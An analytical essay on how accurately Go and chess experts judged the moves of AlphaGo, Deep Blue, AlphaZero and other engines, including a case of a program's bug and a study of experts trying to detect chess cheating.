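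Wu also found that KataGo's evaluation of the game hardly changed over move 37 and the two or three moves after it. Lee's reply was fine, and both players had other options that were about as good, including a more ordinary move for AlphaGo in place of move 37. By that evaluation, move 37 didn't decide the game, although Quartz had called it "pivotal" two days after it was played.

The commentators who first suspected an error were therefore wrong, but they corrected themselves quickly. Many later admirers overrated move 37, treating it as decisive when several other moves were equally good. It still fits the definition of a superhuman move because strong humans would not have chosen it, but AlphaGo had not found a win that everyone else had missed.

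Wu's explanation of why professionals didn't consider the move is more useful than the number. He writes that there are no critical tactics around it, and that a Go player can easily see the plausible continuations and the shapes they lead to. It is much harder to judge whether those shapes will be worth having over the next 50 to 100 moves, which he thinks nobody can calculate, including the engines. If he is right, an extra hour of thought would not have helped Redmond much, because he could already see what would happen next. He lacked experience of positions like this turning out well. Wu is an amateur player, but he has spent years looking at engine analysis. He considers the move an extension of what top professionals already do when they play moves on intuition that most strong amateurs would never consider.

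### Commentators often couldn't tell who was ahead

A commentator who doesn't know who is winning will have trouble telling a careless move from a safe one. Lee appeared to be in control for most of game 1, and AlphaGo seemed to take the lead only in the last twenty minutes before Lee resigned. Reviewing the game afterwards, however, Ormerod thought that AlphaGo had a favourable position early on, that Lee started to come back with move 81, and that Lee lost the game with move 129 after two questionable moves.

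The live impression may not have been entirely wrong. Scientific American's *AI Computer Wins First Match against Master Go Champion* reports that David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, who had been watching the program's statistics in a technical room, said Lee had "pushed AlphaGo to its limits". That doesn't sound like a game that was one-sided from the start. During play, Redmond told the journalists that AlphaGo was playing more aggressively than it had against Fan. This observation about style was safer than a claim about who was ahead.

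In a recap for the American Go E-Journal two days later, Redmond said he thought Lee had chosen an unusual opening in game 1 to take the computer out of its database of known positions. DeepMind's programmers had since told him that AlphaGo has no such database and recognises patterns it has learned, so it does not need an exact match. Experts had expected AlphaGo to have the weaknesses of an older kind of program.

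The gap between AlphaGo's assessment and the commentators' was clearer in game 2. Demis Hassabis said afterwards that AlphaGo had been confident of victory from about the midpoint, but the American Go E-Journal reported that the professional commentators couldn't tell who was ahead. Lee said he had never felt he was leading, which is consistent with AlphaGo's assessment. An, who reviewed the game knowing the result, thought control had passed back and forth several times before the endgame.

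Shenoute, in *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, reports hearing Kim Myungwan say, at around move 150, that Lee had made no mistakes, except perhaps for not starting a fight at the top of the board. Yet Lee was losing. He probably hadn't started with the worse side, since he had White, which AlphaGo's data favored under the rules of the match. So he must have lost ground somewhere in those 150 moves. Either Kim missed one or two real mistakes, or Lee made many slightly inferior moves, none of them bad enough for a human to notice. The second possibility fits Wu's description of modern engines. He says that they build up small long-term advantages through one good trade after another, and that no human outplays them at this.

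Kim was judging Lee's moves, which should be easier for a human expert to judge than AlphaGo's. An expert could still miss small mistakes in them, because the value of a move depends on how well the opponent can exploit it. A move that was adequate against any human could be a small mistake against AlphaGo, and a commentator whose experience came from human games would have no reason to object to it.

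### Move 167

Late in game 2, AlphaGo played move 167, which seemed to give Lee a fighting chance. Commentators said it looked like a blatant mistake, but Lee resigned 44 moves later.

An suggested in his review that a slack-looking move by AlphaGo might be better understood as "a declaration of victory". AlphaGo played to win by any margin, so if it was far enough ahead, it could have made the move without lowering its chance of winning. Hassabis's statement that AlphaGo had been confident since the midpoint supports this reading.

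An's suggestion is plausible, but he phrased it as a question, and the result of the game can't confirm it. The program's high estimate of its winning chances can't confirm it either, since three days later its estimate was also high in a position it was about to lose. The commentators were probably wrong, but a modern engine could settle the question by comparing move 167 with the best alternative.

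An's suggestion also doesn't work well as a rule for live commentary. Commentators could use it to excuse any slack move as long as AlphaGo was ahead, but in game 2 they didn't know whether it was. In game 4 AlphaGo also played moves that looked slack or worse, but those weren't a declaration of victory.

### Lee's move 78 and AlphaGo's collapse

After game 3, An and Ormerod wrote that AlphaGo was stronger than any known human player. For most of game 4, the next day, they seemed to be right. Lee had taken territory around the edges and let AlphaGo build up the centre, then tried to break into it. By move 76, commentators were starting to feel he had no hope.

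Lee then played move 78, a wedge between two of AlphaGo's stones in the centre. Gu Li called it a "divine move" and said he had not foreseen it at all. Go Game Guru called it "a brilliant tesuji" (a clever tactical move). AlphaGo replied badly, and its play got much worse a few moves later. It resigned after move 180.

Garlock (2016) reports in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* that, by the day after the game, Redmond was convinced that move 78 "didn't actually work", even though it had somehow led AlphaGo into a fatal mistake. Redmond had reviewed the game carefully and gone over the key points with members of DeepMind's team on the evening of the game and again at breakfast, and they were still trying to understand what had happened.

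Some amateurs had doubts even sooner. On the day of the game, apetresc (2016) opened a forum discussion, *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, to ask whether the wedge works against the best defence. AlphaGo had answered at K10, on one side of the wedge, but apetresc suspected that if it had played at L10 instead, White's stones could have survived only by winning a *ko*, a fight in which the players take turns recapturing a single stone and must make threats elsewhere on the board before each recapture. Black had plenty of threats, so White would probably have lost the ko.

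If Redmond is right, commentators first rated move 78 too highly, but it still wasn't a mistake. Lee was already losing and had little to give up, and the move was a superb gamble. Commentators who called it brilliant or a "divine move" could have meant that it was hard to answer or that it worked against any reply.

AlphaGo's answer, move 79, was a real error. The program then estimated its chance of winning at about 70%, and the estimate stayed high until around move 87, when it suddenly fell. For several turns, AlphaGo overestimated its chances while its lead was disappearing. A supervisor who could see this estimate would have had less reason to worry than one watching only the board.

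It isn't clear that anyone identified move 79 as the mistake when AlphaGo played it. Attention was on Lee's wedge, which had surprised even Gu Li. To call AlphaGo's reply a mistake, a commentator would have had to see that a different reply refuted the wedge, and Redmond reached that conclusion only after a careful review. Commentators may well have sensed that Lee had gained something, but they couldn't have concluded from that alone whether AlphaGo had gone wrong or Lee's move had been too strong for any defence.

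IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025) reports that Silver cancelled the team's activities for the next day so they could look for bugs, and that they found none. Ioannis Antonoglou, a team member, told IT Brew that the only bug was Lee's ingenious move. His explanation is generous to Lee but fits poorly with Redmond's analysis. If a good answer to move 78 existed, AlphaGo failed to find it even though its software was working as designed.

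Observers suggested how this could happen. In *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, a user called Uberdude reported Hassabis as saying that AlphaGo had estimated the chance of Lee playing the wedge at less than one in ten thousand. Under the search rule from the first section, if two moves have the same average result so far, a move with a policy probability of 20% will receive about 2,000 visits before the bonus for a move at one in ten thousand catches up. AlphaGo would therefore have spent very little of its search on the wedge beforehand. Ormerod similarly suggested that the search had passed over the important line because it looked irrelevant.

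This explains why AlphaGo did not anticipate the move, but it does not explain as well why the reply was bad. Once Lee had played the wedge, AlphaGo's search started from that move and could no longer overlook it. The program may have had little earlier analysis to reuse, as Uberdude suggested, or its search may have neglected another unlikely move later in the sequence. These are guesses by outsiders, and Ormerod made his before any detailed analysis was available.

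AlphaGo's move 37 and Lee's move 78 had the same estimated probability, roughly one in ten thousand. KataGo rates move 37 as good, while Redmond thought move 78 failed against the best defence. A very low probability was a sign that a move would surprise people or programs, but it was almost no help in judging whether the move was good.

From move 87 to move 101, AlphaGo made a series of very bad moves, which Ormerod described as typical of programs that use its kind of search. When such a program is losing, it rates nearly every sensible move poorly, and it may pick moves that work only if the opponent ignores an obvious threat. These tend to make the position worse, because the opponent answers the threat and the program has wasted an opportunity.

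People had no trouble recognising these errors. Hassabis, who could see the estimate, wrote on Twitter during the game that AlphaGo had become confused at move 87 and was in trouble. Later that day, apetresc opened the forum discussion by writing that AlphaGo had "basically melted down" and thrown away its remaining chances in the area. But most of the damage was already done. An overseer who objected only when AlphaGo's moves became absurd would have caught eight bad moves in a row but missed the earlier move that led to them.

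### The win that AlphaGo missed in game 5

The clearest example of experts seeing further than AlphaGo comes from the last game. From move 48 onwards, AlphaGo, playing White, fought in the bottom right corner with stones at risk of capture. *Challenge Match* (Fan, Gu and Zhou, 2016) calls move 54 excellent and explains that White's stones would have decided the game on the spot if they had escaped. After moves 56 and 57, many live commentators had already found the line that would have given Black serious trouble. AlphaGo chose a different move 58, Lee answered, and White's group died.

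The commentators knew what AlphaGo should play before it played something else, and the variations could be checked. In one, Black tries to capture White's stones directly and loses his own. In the other, Black resists more strongly but still can't kill the group after sixteen moves. Redmond speculated that AlphaGo had missed a pattern called the tombstone squeeze, in which a player sacrifices stones to leave the opponent's group short of *liberties*, the empty points next to it. People learn to recognise the pattern as a unit, while a program that has to work it out from scratch must search a long sequence of moves. Hassabis also said AlphaGo had made a "bad mistake" early in the game.

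Fan and colleagues, however, checked AlphaGo's data and found that its estimated chance of winning had barely changed over the exchange. They conclude that the choice was foolish if one is looking for the best move, but that White wasn't behind. The dead stones still had some value because they allowed a large move at the bottom of the board that would have failed before. By move 68, AlphaGo's estimate had risen above 70%.

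AlphaGo could still have made a mistake even though its estimate stayed flat. If a program hasn't found a winning line, its estimate doesn't account for that line and won't fall when the program fails to play it. Suppose AlphaGo estimated its chances at 56%, as it did at move 26, when correct play would have brought them close to 100%. After missing the winning line, it could still estimate 56%, and be accurate about the new position, despite having lost more than 40 percentage points. That is a large mistake by the definition used here, though AlphaGo would still be the favorite because its earlier position had been much better than it estimated.

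How much it lost is still in dispute. Ormerod and An thought that AlphaGo's play from move 48 to move 58 gave Lee the lead, and Ormerod judged the game about even again by move 90. AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning was 84% at that point. The rest of the game somewhat supports that estimate, since it rose to 92% by move 144 and Lee never regained the lead. But this is one game, and the stronger player would probably win from an even position too.

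Lee correctly judged that AlphaGo had just made a mistake, but he apparently misjudged who was winning, and the combination may have hurt him. According to Fan and colleagues, he was delighted with what he had gained on that side of the board, and they suspect that feeling ahead was the main reason he played cautiously at move 79, when he would normally have pushed out into the centre. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) describes the commentators as also "going back-and-forth" over who was on top.

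In its summary of the game, written after AlphaGo had won, Google said that an early move "looked like a mistake" but might have been "a creative and effective new move". This probably refers to the fight in the corner. If so, it shows how quickly the story of move 37 had changed people's expectations. People had suspected that move 37, which was sound, was an error. Five days later, a move that DeepMind's own chief executive called a bad mistake could be excused as possible hidden genius. The professionals who objected to it had read out the winning line, so they had better grounds than a feeling that the move was odd.

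Wu's account of modern engines may explain why experts did well here and badly on move 37. He says that engines are extremely good in "smooth" positions, where many moves are plausible and each involves small trade-offs. They are weakest in deep, precise tactics, where professionals can still occasionally out-calculate them. Move 37 was played in a smooth position, while the corner fight in game 5 was decided by a sequence that either worked or didn't. A human objection should therefore carry more weight when it comes with a concrete line of play. Move 79 in game 4 shows why this shouldn't be relied on too much. That error was also tactical, but the position was unfamiliar, and even Redmond seems to have needed time after the game to work out that Lee's wedge could be refuted.

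### The cases side by side

| Move | Verdict at the time | Later judgement | Was the first verdict right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 2, AlphaGo's move 37 | Redmond called it very strange; Garlock had thought it a mistake; Fan Hui came to admire it during the game | KataGo rates it as good, with other moves about as good | The suspicion of a mistake was a brief false alarm |
| Game 2, AlphaGo's move 167 | Commentators said it looked like a blatant mistake | An suggested that AlphaGo was already winning safely | Probably a false alarm |
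| Game 4, Lee's move 78 | Gu Li and others hailed it as brilliant | Redmond concluded by the next day that it didn't work | Too generous, though a very good practical try |
| Game 4, AlphaGo's move 79 | Attention was on Lee's wedge, with no clear call that the reply was wrong | A real mistake, which AlphaGo's estimate didn't reflect until about move 87 | Probably a miss |
| Game 4, AlphaGo's moves 87 to 101 | Hassabis reported during the game that the program was confused | Ormerod judged them very bad | A hit, with help from AlphaGo's own data |
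| Game 5, AlphaGo's moves 48 to 58 | Many live commentaries found the winning line before AlphaGo missed it | Hassabis called it a bad mistake; Fan and colleagues say White was still not behind | A hit |

The hits and false alarms in this table can't be turned into a meaningful rate. The table covers at most 17 of the 517 moves AlphaGo played in the match, counting every AlphaGo move in the two longer sequences, and people remember these because something dramatic happened. A false-alarm rate would require a verdict on every good move, including the hundreds that commentators didn't remark on. A hit rate would require a complete list of AlphaGo's mistakes, including any that nobody has noticed, which only a stronger engine could supply. The rows also aren't independent, because a commentator in game 5 had already seen move 37 and the collapse in game 4.

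In game 5, some commentators thought Lee's move 69 went too deep into AlphaGo's area, but AlphaGo would have played the same move. Many thought his move 143 was too passive, and AlphaGo's analysis supported this view. Fan and his colleagues had not thought of AlphaGo's move 40, a jump towards the centre that connected its scattered groups, but all of them thought it was right as soon as they saw it.

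## How grandmasters read Deep Blue, AlphaZero and live engine games

Chess experts were misjudging machines decades before AlphaGo. The chess record also has an advantage over the Go record, because tablebases prove which moves are mistakes in endings with very few pieces.

### An ending with known answers

In the late 1970s, Ken Thompson of Bell Labs built a complete database for the ending of king and queen against king and rook. According to van Emden and Vellino's *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, it had about 4 million entries, each pairing a position with a best move. The side with the queen normally wins, but Thompson's chess machine, Belle, could use the database to defend with the rook for as long as possible.

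Frederic Friedel, a co-founder of the chess software company ChessBase, writes in *How God plays chess* that he and Thompson invited top players at a New Jersey tournament to win with the queen. The players said it was "quite easy" and then failed repeatedly. The best known of them was Walter Browne, a grandmaster and several times US champion. *MARK RUBERY CHESS* dates Browne's attempt to 1978, while Friedel remembers the tournament as being in the early 1980s. Browne didn't win within fifty moves, the point at which a player can claim a draw if there has been no capture or pawn move. He prepared for a rematch and won the rook on move 50, the last move allowed.

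Browne was right that his position was winning, but he had trouble finding the moves. Players had understandably expected this to be easy. Rubery points out that the ending looks simple in tournaments because the defender usually doesn't know how to make it hard. Grandmasters had judged its difficulty by playing opponents who defended it badly, which is a different task from winning against good defence.

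Belle's defence was perfect, so any grandmaster who called one of its moves a mistake would have been wrong. People could still learn from the moves. Rubery mentions that the English grandmaster John Nunn later described one of the defender's set-ups as a "third-rank defence", a pattern human players can remember and use.

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, was interested in how much of a machine's play could be put into human terms like these. Van Emden and Vellino explain his idea by comparing ways to program the queen-against-rook ending. At one extreme, the program looks up the answer in Thompson's database and does almost no calculation. At the other, it stores only the rules of chess and searches possible continuations before each move. Other programs fall between these extremes. They use general rules, such as "in positions with these features, play this kind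 of move", or divide the ending into smaller goals and search only for a way to reach the next one.

All these programs could play equally well, but Michie also wanted people to be able to understand what a program was doing. A database entry gives a move without showing how it helps to win, and a search through millions of positions is no easier for a person to follow. Michie used the term *human window* for the range in which a machine's play stays intelligible to the people supervising it. Yudkowsky's similarly named Kasparov Window concerns whether people can find and exploit a program's flaws, but even a program that plays perfectly can be outside Michie's window. Thompson later found a six-piece ending, rook and knight against two knights, in which the best play for both sides lasts 262 moves. Those moves are easy to check against the database, but checking them doesn't explain why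 they work.

### The commentators at the Deep Blue match

Garry Kasparov beat Deep Blue 4–2 in February 1996 and lost the rematch 3½–2½ in New York in May 1997. Between the matches, IBM doubled the machine's speed to about 200 million positions per second and hired a grandmaster, Joel Benjamin, to work on its chess knowledge. Even then, Deep Blue was at most slightly stronger than Kasparov, so an expert had much more reason to suspect that an odd move was a mistake when Deep Blue played it than when AlphaGo did.

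*Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, by the computer scientists Schaeffer and Plaat (1997), gives the most detailed account of the live commentary. Grandmaster Yasser Seirawan and International Master Maurice Ashley analysed the games on stage for an audience of up to 500. Commentators, audience and press tended to praise Kasparov's play and look for flaws in Deep Blue's, which Schaeffer and Plaat thought was partly offset by a third commentator, Mike Valvo, who knew computer chess well. The commentators enjoyed making fun of moves that looked typical of a computer. They also watched Kasparov's face for clues about who was winning, so some of their verdicts partly reflected his view of the position.

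The commentators also had help from Fritz, the 1995 computer world champion, whose analysis was displayed on a screen on the stage. In the first game, Fritz's evaluations differed greatly from the experts' and, reportedly, from Deep Blue's. Because the two engines disagreed, the commentators couldn't simply defer to the computer.

Much of Deep Blue's play was fairly easy to anticipate. *Kasparov vs. DEEP BLUE*, a spectator's account of one of the games, says Seirawan often predicted each player's next move and explained its pros and cons. This is compatible with Arbital's argument about Deep Blue, which is only that nobody could predict every move. The disputes about the match concern a few moves that nobody foresaw.

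### The random rook move in game 1

Kasparov had White in the first game. At one point Deep Blue suddenly opened up the position and the commentators began to worry about him, but he had seen through the complications and reached a winning ending. Deep Blue then made a strange move with a rook, 44...Rd1, and lost immediately. (The number counts the moves, the dots mark a move by Black, and Rd1 means that a rook goes to the square d1.)

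Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's builders, said in a radio interview with Foo (*Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, 2014) that a bug had caused the move. Deep Blue had been calculating a move that would prolong the game, but at the last second the bug made it switch to one that was effectively random.

Robert Hyatt, who wrote the chess program Crafty, at first called this story nonsense. He argued in the forum thread *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?* that nobody would program an engine to choose a random move. Another user then quoted *Behind Deep Blue*, a book by Feng-hsiung Hsu, who led the machine's development. Hsu wrote that Deep Blue had been going to play 44...Rf5. The same bug, which was in the program's time management, had made a smaller version of the machine needlessly lose a pawn in a training game. Hsu's colleague Joe Hoane fixed it on the night after game 1. Hyatt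 accepted that he had been wrong about the bug.

The famous rook move was bad, but it probably only shortened a game that Deep Blue was already losing. *The Man vs. The Machine documentary* (Friedel, 2014) reproduces John Nunn's 1997 analysis of the position. In Nunn's main line after the better 44...Rf5+, White still promotes a pawn to a queen and wins. Analysts found after the game that Deep Blue could have drawn earlier, once the queens had come off the board. Under the strict definition from the first section, the mistake must therefore have been an earlier, less conspicuous move.

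The move became famous because of how Kasparov supposedly interpreted it. The statistician Nate Silver argued in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that it shook Kasparov's confidence. According to Boyd's summary, Silver claims that Kasparov took such counterintuitive play for "a sign of superior intelligence". If so, Kasparov attributed a random move to deep reasoning.

The evidence for this is thin. Campbell told Foo he had heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night trying to find the logic behind the move, and he presented the move's effect on Kasparov as his own theory. Kasparov, through his aide Mig Greengard, called the idea ridiculous and said the move had no impact on him. Hyatt also continued to dismiss that part of the story as speculation.

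A denial seventeen years later isn't decisive, since few people would want to admit to such an error. But accounts by people close to Kasparov also fit badly with Silver's version. Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich, who describe the match from inside Kasparov's camp in *A new era*, write that in game 1 Deep Blue played like the computers they were used to, with good tactics and little grasp of long-term weaknesses. Kasparov himself later called it "the time-wasting computer from game one". Neither remark suggests that he left the first game in awe.

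Hyatt's first reaction is better evidence that experts can make this kind of error. According to another user in the discussion, Hyatt had earlier suggested that 44...Rd1 might have been the best move Deep Blue could see, which would have required an incredibly deep search. He was an expert on chess programs and had plenty of time to think, but he still came up with a rationale for a move that had no reason behind it. An engine's reputation can lead people to find explanations for its moves, whether or not the moves are any good.

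Many retellings confuse the bad move that a bug produced in game 1 with the good move in game 2 that made Kasparov suspect cheating. TIME suggests that the bug produced the move that raised his suspicion, and Finley, writing for Wired, attributes what Seirawan called "an incredibly refined move" to the bug. Seirawan was describing a move that defends while ahead and removes any hint of counterplay, which fits game 2.

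### The bishop move that looked too good

In game 2 Deep Blue had White and gradually restricted Kasparov's pieces. Everyone expected it to play Qb6, a queen attack that seemed to win pawns. Instead, it exchanged pawns on move 36 and played Be4 on move 37, placing a bishop in front of Black's e-pawn.

Nunn's notes explain why these moves impressed people. If White had taken the pawns with 36.Qb6, Black could have pushed his e-pawn, opened lines for his pieces and gained considerable counterplay for the two pawns. After 37.Be4, the e-pawn couldn't move and Black could only wait. Nunn found it remarkable that Deep Blue had declined the pawns, because most programs, including Fritz, took them immediately.

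Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich report that 37.Be4 surprised many observers, and that the game astonished the audience, the commentators and the press room. Nobody seems to have thought the move was bad. Kasparov recognised its strength at once, but he couldn't believe that a machine had found it. After game 3 he said that only the world's top players could find such a move, and wrongly suggested that people might have been choosing moves for Deep Blue.

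After the game, his team had tried to test its suspicions by checking whether its own computers would choose the same moves in several positions. The check was sensible, but a weak engine can make a strong engine's good move look inexplicable. The team's programs were much slower than Deep Blue, so if they chose moves that won pawns, they most likely hadn't searched far enough to find the drawbacks.

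Deep Blue's log, which Hyatt posted, shows a simple reason for the move. The program first ranked 37.Qb6 highest, scoring it at 53 and then at 55 when it searched one step further. At the next step the score fell to 32 because the search had found better defences for Black. Deep Blue then compared the alternatives, scored Be4 at 37 and played it. If these scores are in hundredths of a pawn, as is usual, Deep Blue's most famous move scored a twentieth of a pawn higher than Qb6. Hyatt saw the same pattern when he ran his own program on the position, and he concluded that Kasparov had been wrong about the tactics. Qb6 didn't win a pawn safely, and a deep enough search could find this without any humanlike sense of danger.

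Accounts differ on how long Deep Blue spent on 37.Be4, which mattered at the time because Kasparov's team found the program's use of time suspicious. Schaeffer and Plaat say it took about fifteen minutes, but Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich say it spent the fifteen minutes on move 35. The log supports Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich, since its clock for move 37 stops at 199, apparently seconds, which is close to the program's normal three minutes.

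Shortly after the match, Kasparov wrote that Deep Blue had shown "a very human sense of danger" and might deserve a Nobel Prize. He reconsidered in *Deep Thinking* (2017), excerpted in a forum post by Leto in *Kasparov-Deep Thought 1997 (second game)*. He apologised to the Deep Blue team, but wrote that ordinary commercial engines could reproduce all its best moves within five years. The engine on his laptop took less than ten seconds to rate 37.Be4 slightly above the expected queen move. He concluded that the bishop move was good but "not as superior as we all believed at the time".

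Later engines evaluated AlphaGo's move 37 in much the same way. Some observers had suspected a slip in Go, and others had suspected a hidden grandmaster in chess. Both groups assumed that the program couldn't have produced such a move in normal operation.

### A resignation in a drawn position

Eight moves later, Kasparov resigned. He was far behind, and Deep Blue had just attacked his queen with a rook. His only active idea was to move the queen to e3 and start checking White's king, but he dismissed this without working it out.

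He should have tried it. On the previous move Deep Blue had moved its king towards the centre (44.Kf1). Nunn marks this as a mistake, and in his analysis White wins if the king goes to the corner instead. After 45...Qe3 White can take a bishop, but Black's quiet reply 46...Re8 then threatens *perpetual check*, a series of checks that the king can't escape, which draws the game. White can try to avoid the checks with 47.h4, but this fails to another pawn move, 47...h5, whose purpose becomes clear only at the end of a long variation.

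According to Hartston (1997), in *Chess*, C.J. Tan of IBM came on stage during game 3, two days after the earlier game, and announced that his team had fed 45...Qe3 to Deep Blue. After several minutes, it had evaluated the position as a draw.

Kasparov had therefore let a real mistake pass, and *Deep Thinking* explains why. He writes that computers are good at seeing long series of checks, so it was "inconceivable" that Deep Blue would let its king be chased when it had simple ways to prevent it. He barely noticed the king move. He was also exhausted, ashamed of his play and wondering how the machine had improved so much since game 1. Greengard's summary was that "the computer gets the benefit of the doubt", and Kasparov was sure he would not have given up against any human opponent.

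Kasparov's inference had some basis, since Deep Blue was very good at forcing lines, but even great confidence in the machine didn't justify resigning. If he had put the chance of a mistake that allowed a draw at only 2%, playing on would still have been worth an average of 0.01 points, while resigning was worth nothing. A few more minutes at the board would have taken energy and some dignity, but they couldn't have lowered his score. An expert can reasonably believe that a strong engine is nearly always right and still check its move when checking is easy and the stakes are high.

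The test Kasparov failed was a hard one. Schaeffer and Plaat note that the draw was just beyond Deep Blue's search horizon, and apparently beyond Kasparov's. Nobody in the hall seems to have pointed it out. Kasparov learned about it from his own team the next day, after players on the internet had found it with engines. A participant in the forum discussion *Deep Blue* recalls that several analysts spent all night using every computer they had to convince people that the position was drawn.

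Some people still doubted the draw years later. In *Kasparov-Deep Thought 1997 (second game)*, MikeGL reposted analysis from 2007 in which the engine Rybka played 47.Qd7+ and seemed to keep a winning attack. Another user replied with a line ending in 51...h5 that appeared to hold the draw. Tsvetkov insisted that White was winning and said Stockfish gave White a large advantage in one of the resulting endings, but someone who disagreed reported that Stockfish and two other engines scored it at exactly zero. The position has too many pieces for a tablebase to settle. Deep Blue's later evaluation, Nunn's notes and most published analysis favour a draw.

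A week after the match, the English grandmaster Raymond Keene argued that Kasparov had defeated himself. *How Kasparov lost* (Keene, 1997) cites the resignation as the main evidence that Kasparov had let the machine's calculating ability awe him. Keene already knew the result of the match, which makes it easy to treat a single error as the cause, but Kasparov's own account agrees with him on this point.

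### Who was winning in the later games

Experts misjudged several other games, usually by overrating Kasparov's chances. In game 3 many thought Deep Blue's position was close to collapse, but Kasparov gave up a pawn and never had a serious winning chance after that. In game 4 he reached an ending that looked winning, and most experts expected him to win, but Deep Blue drew. In game 5 the commentators and several well-known grandmasters again wrongly expected him to win.

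The experts may have evaluated some of the positions correctly even though all three games were drawn. Analysis after game 4 found at least one win that Kasparov had missed, so the people who thought he was winning may have judged the position correctly but overestimated how well he would play it. Scoring such forecasts by the final result would count a correct judgment of the position as an error. Schaeffer and Plaat attribute Kasparov's advantage in that game to indecisive, planless play by Deep Blue, a criticism that people had often made of computers.

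Game 5 is a better example of a defence that people failed to foresee. Kasparov had a pawn on the way to becoming a queen. In the line that The Independent's *Chess* gives, Deep Blue sacrificed material elsewhere and moved its own king up the board, so that when the pawn promoted, it could give perpetual check with a rook. The natural human reaction would have been to try to stop the pawn. Here the purpose of the strange moves became clear within about ten moves, and anyone could then verify it.

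Sometimes an odd move made sense much sooner. *(36) Comp Deep Blue*, a set of notes to game 4, calls an early exchange of bishops by Deep Blue "slightly odd to human eyes" because it gave Black's rook an open line towards a weak white pawn. The annotator expected the machine to bring its king to safety first. One move later, Deep Blue advanced that pawn, and the annotator saw that the exchange had prepared to undermine Black's control of the centre.

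Kasparov lost the last game in 19 moves after falling for a well-known opening trap on move 7. Some observers suspected that he had entered the line on purpose with a refutation prepared. Schaeffer and Plaat thought he had played two standard moves in the wrong order, and his expression of horror supports them. The suspicion resembles the theory about the random rook move, except that the error was now a human's. Some observers looked for a hidden plan in a beginner's error because the strongest human player had made it.

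### AlphaZero's published games

Chess engines became much stronger than any human soon after the Deep Blue match. By the time AlphaZero appeared, nobody expected a grandmaster to catch such a program making a mistake in live play. In December 2017, DeepMind announced that AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish in a hundred-game match, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and published ten of the wins.

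In one of them AlphaZero had a knight stranded next to Stockfish's king. On move 19 it left the knight to be captured and moved a rook to an open line, though it had no immediate checkmate. On move 26 it withdrew its queen to h1, in the corner of the board, where queens seldom accomplish much. But Stockfish's king was exposed, and it had no time to move the rook and knight on the far side of the board off their starting squares, so it was in effect playing without them. Stockfish's knight first moved on move 36. On move 39 AlphaZero captured the rook, which had never moved, and it won the resulting endgame.

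A reader who replays the game can see the idle rook and understand the sacrifice. But at move 19 an expert would have had to judge that Stockfish wouldn't have time to bring its idle pieces into play in the next twenty moves. Wu considers this kind of long-range assessment beyond calculation in Go.

AlphaZero's games delighted professional players. Peter Heine Nielsen, a Danish grandmaster who coached the world champion Magnus Carlsen, compared them to a visit from a superior species that showed people how it played chess. Kasparov wrote in *Science* in 2018 that he was pleased to see a dynamic style like his own. *Game Changer* (2019), a book about the games by the grandmaster Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan, describes recurring patterns, such as advancing a pawn on the edge of the board towards the enemy king.

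The comments support part of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's claim that most of AlphaZero's play is comprehensible. But because all the commentators knew that AlphaZero had won, their comments don't show whether they could have judged its moves in real time. A fair test would have included sacrifices from the games AlphaZero lost and hidden the results from the commentators.

### Engine tournaments and games at odds

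Commentary on engine tournaments, such as the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) and Chess.com's computer championship, is weak evidence of unaided human judgment because the engines' evaluations usually appear next to the board. A commentator who calls a move a blunder just after the score has dropped may be relying on the score, and one who calls a move baffling while the screen shows +2.0 is mostly admitting that they don't understand it. Seirawan and Ashley had a similar problem in 1997, but experts could still sensibly overrule the engine on their screen.

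In games at *odds*, the stronger side starts without one or more of its pieces. Since 2024 grandmasters have played online against versions of Leela Chess Zero that begin a knight or more down. The engine starts in a position that loses against perfect play, so it can win or draw only if its opponent errs. It can therefore benefit from avoiding simplifying exchanges and choosing complicated moves that an ordinary engine would score lower.

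The word "mistake" is hard to apply when a position is already lost, because no move can make its result under perfect play any worse, however badly an engine scores it. A grandmaster who says that Leela just played an inferior move may be judging the position accurately and still run into the trouble that the move was meant to create.

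## How often experts are right, and what a call of "mistake" is worth

Experts have sometimes condemned good moves and overlooked bad ones in famous games, but measuring how often this happens requires an experiment in which the correct answers are already known. The closest experiments come mostly from research on cheating in chess, where players have to judge whether an opponent is secretly getting moves from an engine.

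### Spotting an opponent with an engine

David Smerdon, a grandmaster and economist at the University of Queensland, ran two experiments with a student, Jordan von Hippel. In the first, which von Hippel describes in *The Intricacies of Detecting Chess Cheaters*, eight players rated between about 1700 and 2300 played a 56-game online tournament without knowing who their opponents were. Before each round, the researchers told some players that they would be cheaters. During the game, they sent the cheaters Stockfish's preferred move at moments that seemed critical, which the cheaters could use or ignore. After the tournament, players could file complaints against opponents they suspected. Players gained a point for a correct complaint and lost a point for a false one, while cheaters lost 1.5 points if someone filed a complaint against them. Prize money depended on the totals.

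PedroPinhata reports in *People Overestimate Their Ability To Catch Cheaters, Chess Grandmaster And Researcher Reveals* that 69% of the accusations were correct, which Smerdon compared with 50% for guessing. This figure doesn't measure the share of cheaters that players caught. A player who accused one obvious cheater and missed five others would score 100%. The rules also encouraged caution, because an accusation was worth making only if the player thought cheating was more likely than not. Guesses would be right half the time only if half of the opponents were cheating.

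The best predictor of an accusation was how many blunders the accuser had made in the game, whether or not the opponent was cheating. Neither the number of engine moves nor the difference in rating made players more suspicious. Smerdon suspects that players were blaming their opponents for their own bad play. Another, simpler reason may be that even an ordinary reply can look devastating after a blunder, so a player who blunders often will face many moves that seem too strong.

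The second experiment was an online survey that reused games from the tournament. In *Can You Catch A Chess Cheater?*, Smerdon, writing as smurfo, invited people to guess which of seven games involved cheating. They saw the moves, a graph of an engine's evaluations and the time spent on each move, and they could run their own engines. Von Hippel writes that the researchers balanced the games between cheating and honest play, and that more than 10,000 people took part.

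The more than 4,000 players who verified their ratings scored about 54% on average. Stronger players did better, but experience made more difference, and even people with over ten years of it reached only 58%. Fabiano Caruana, one of the world's best players, got three of his seven right. If 4,000 people had answered by tossing coins, about 31 would have got all seven right. The leaderboard had 45 perfect scores, so many of those players may have been lucky.

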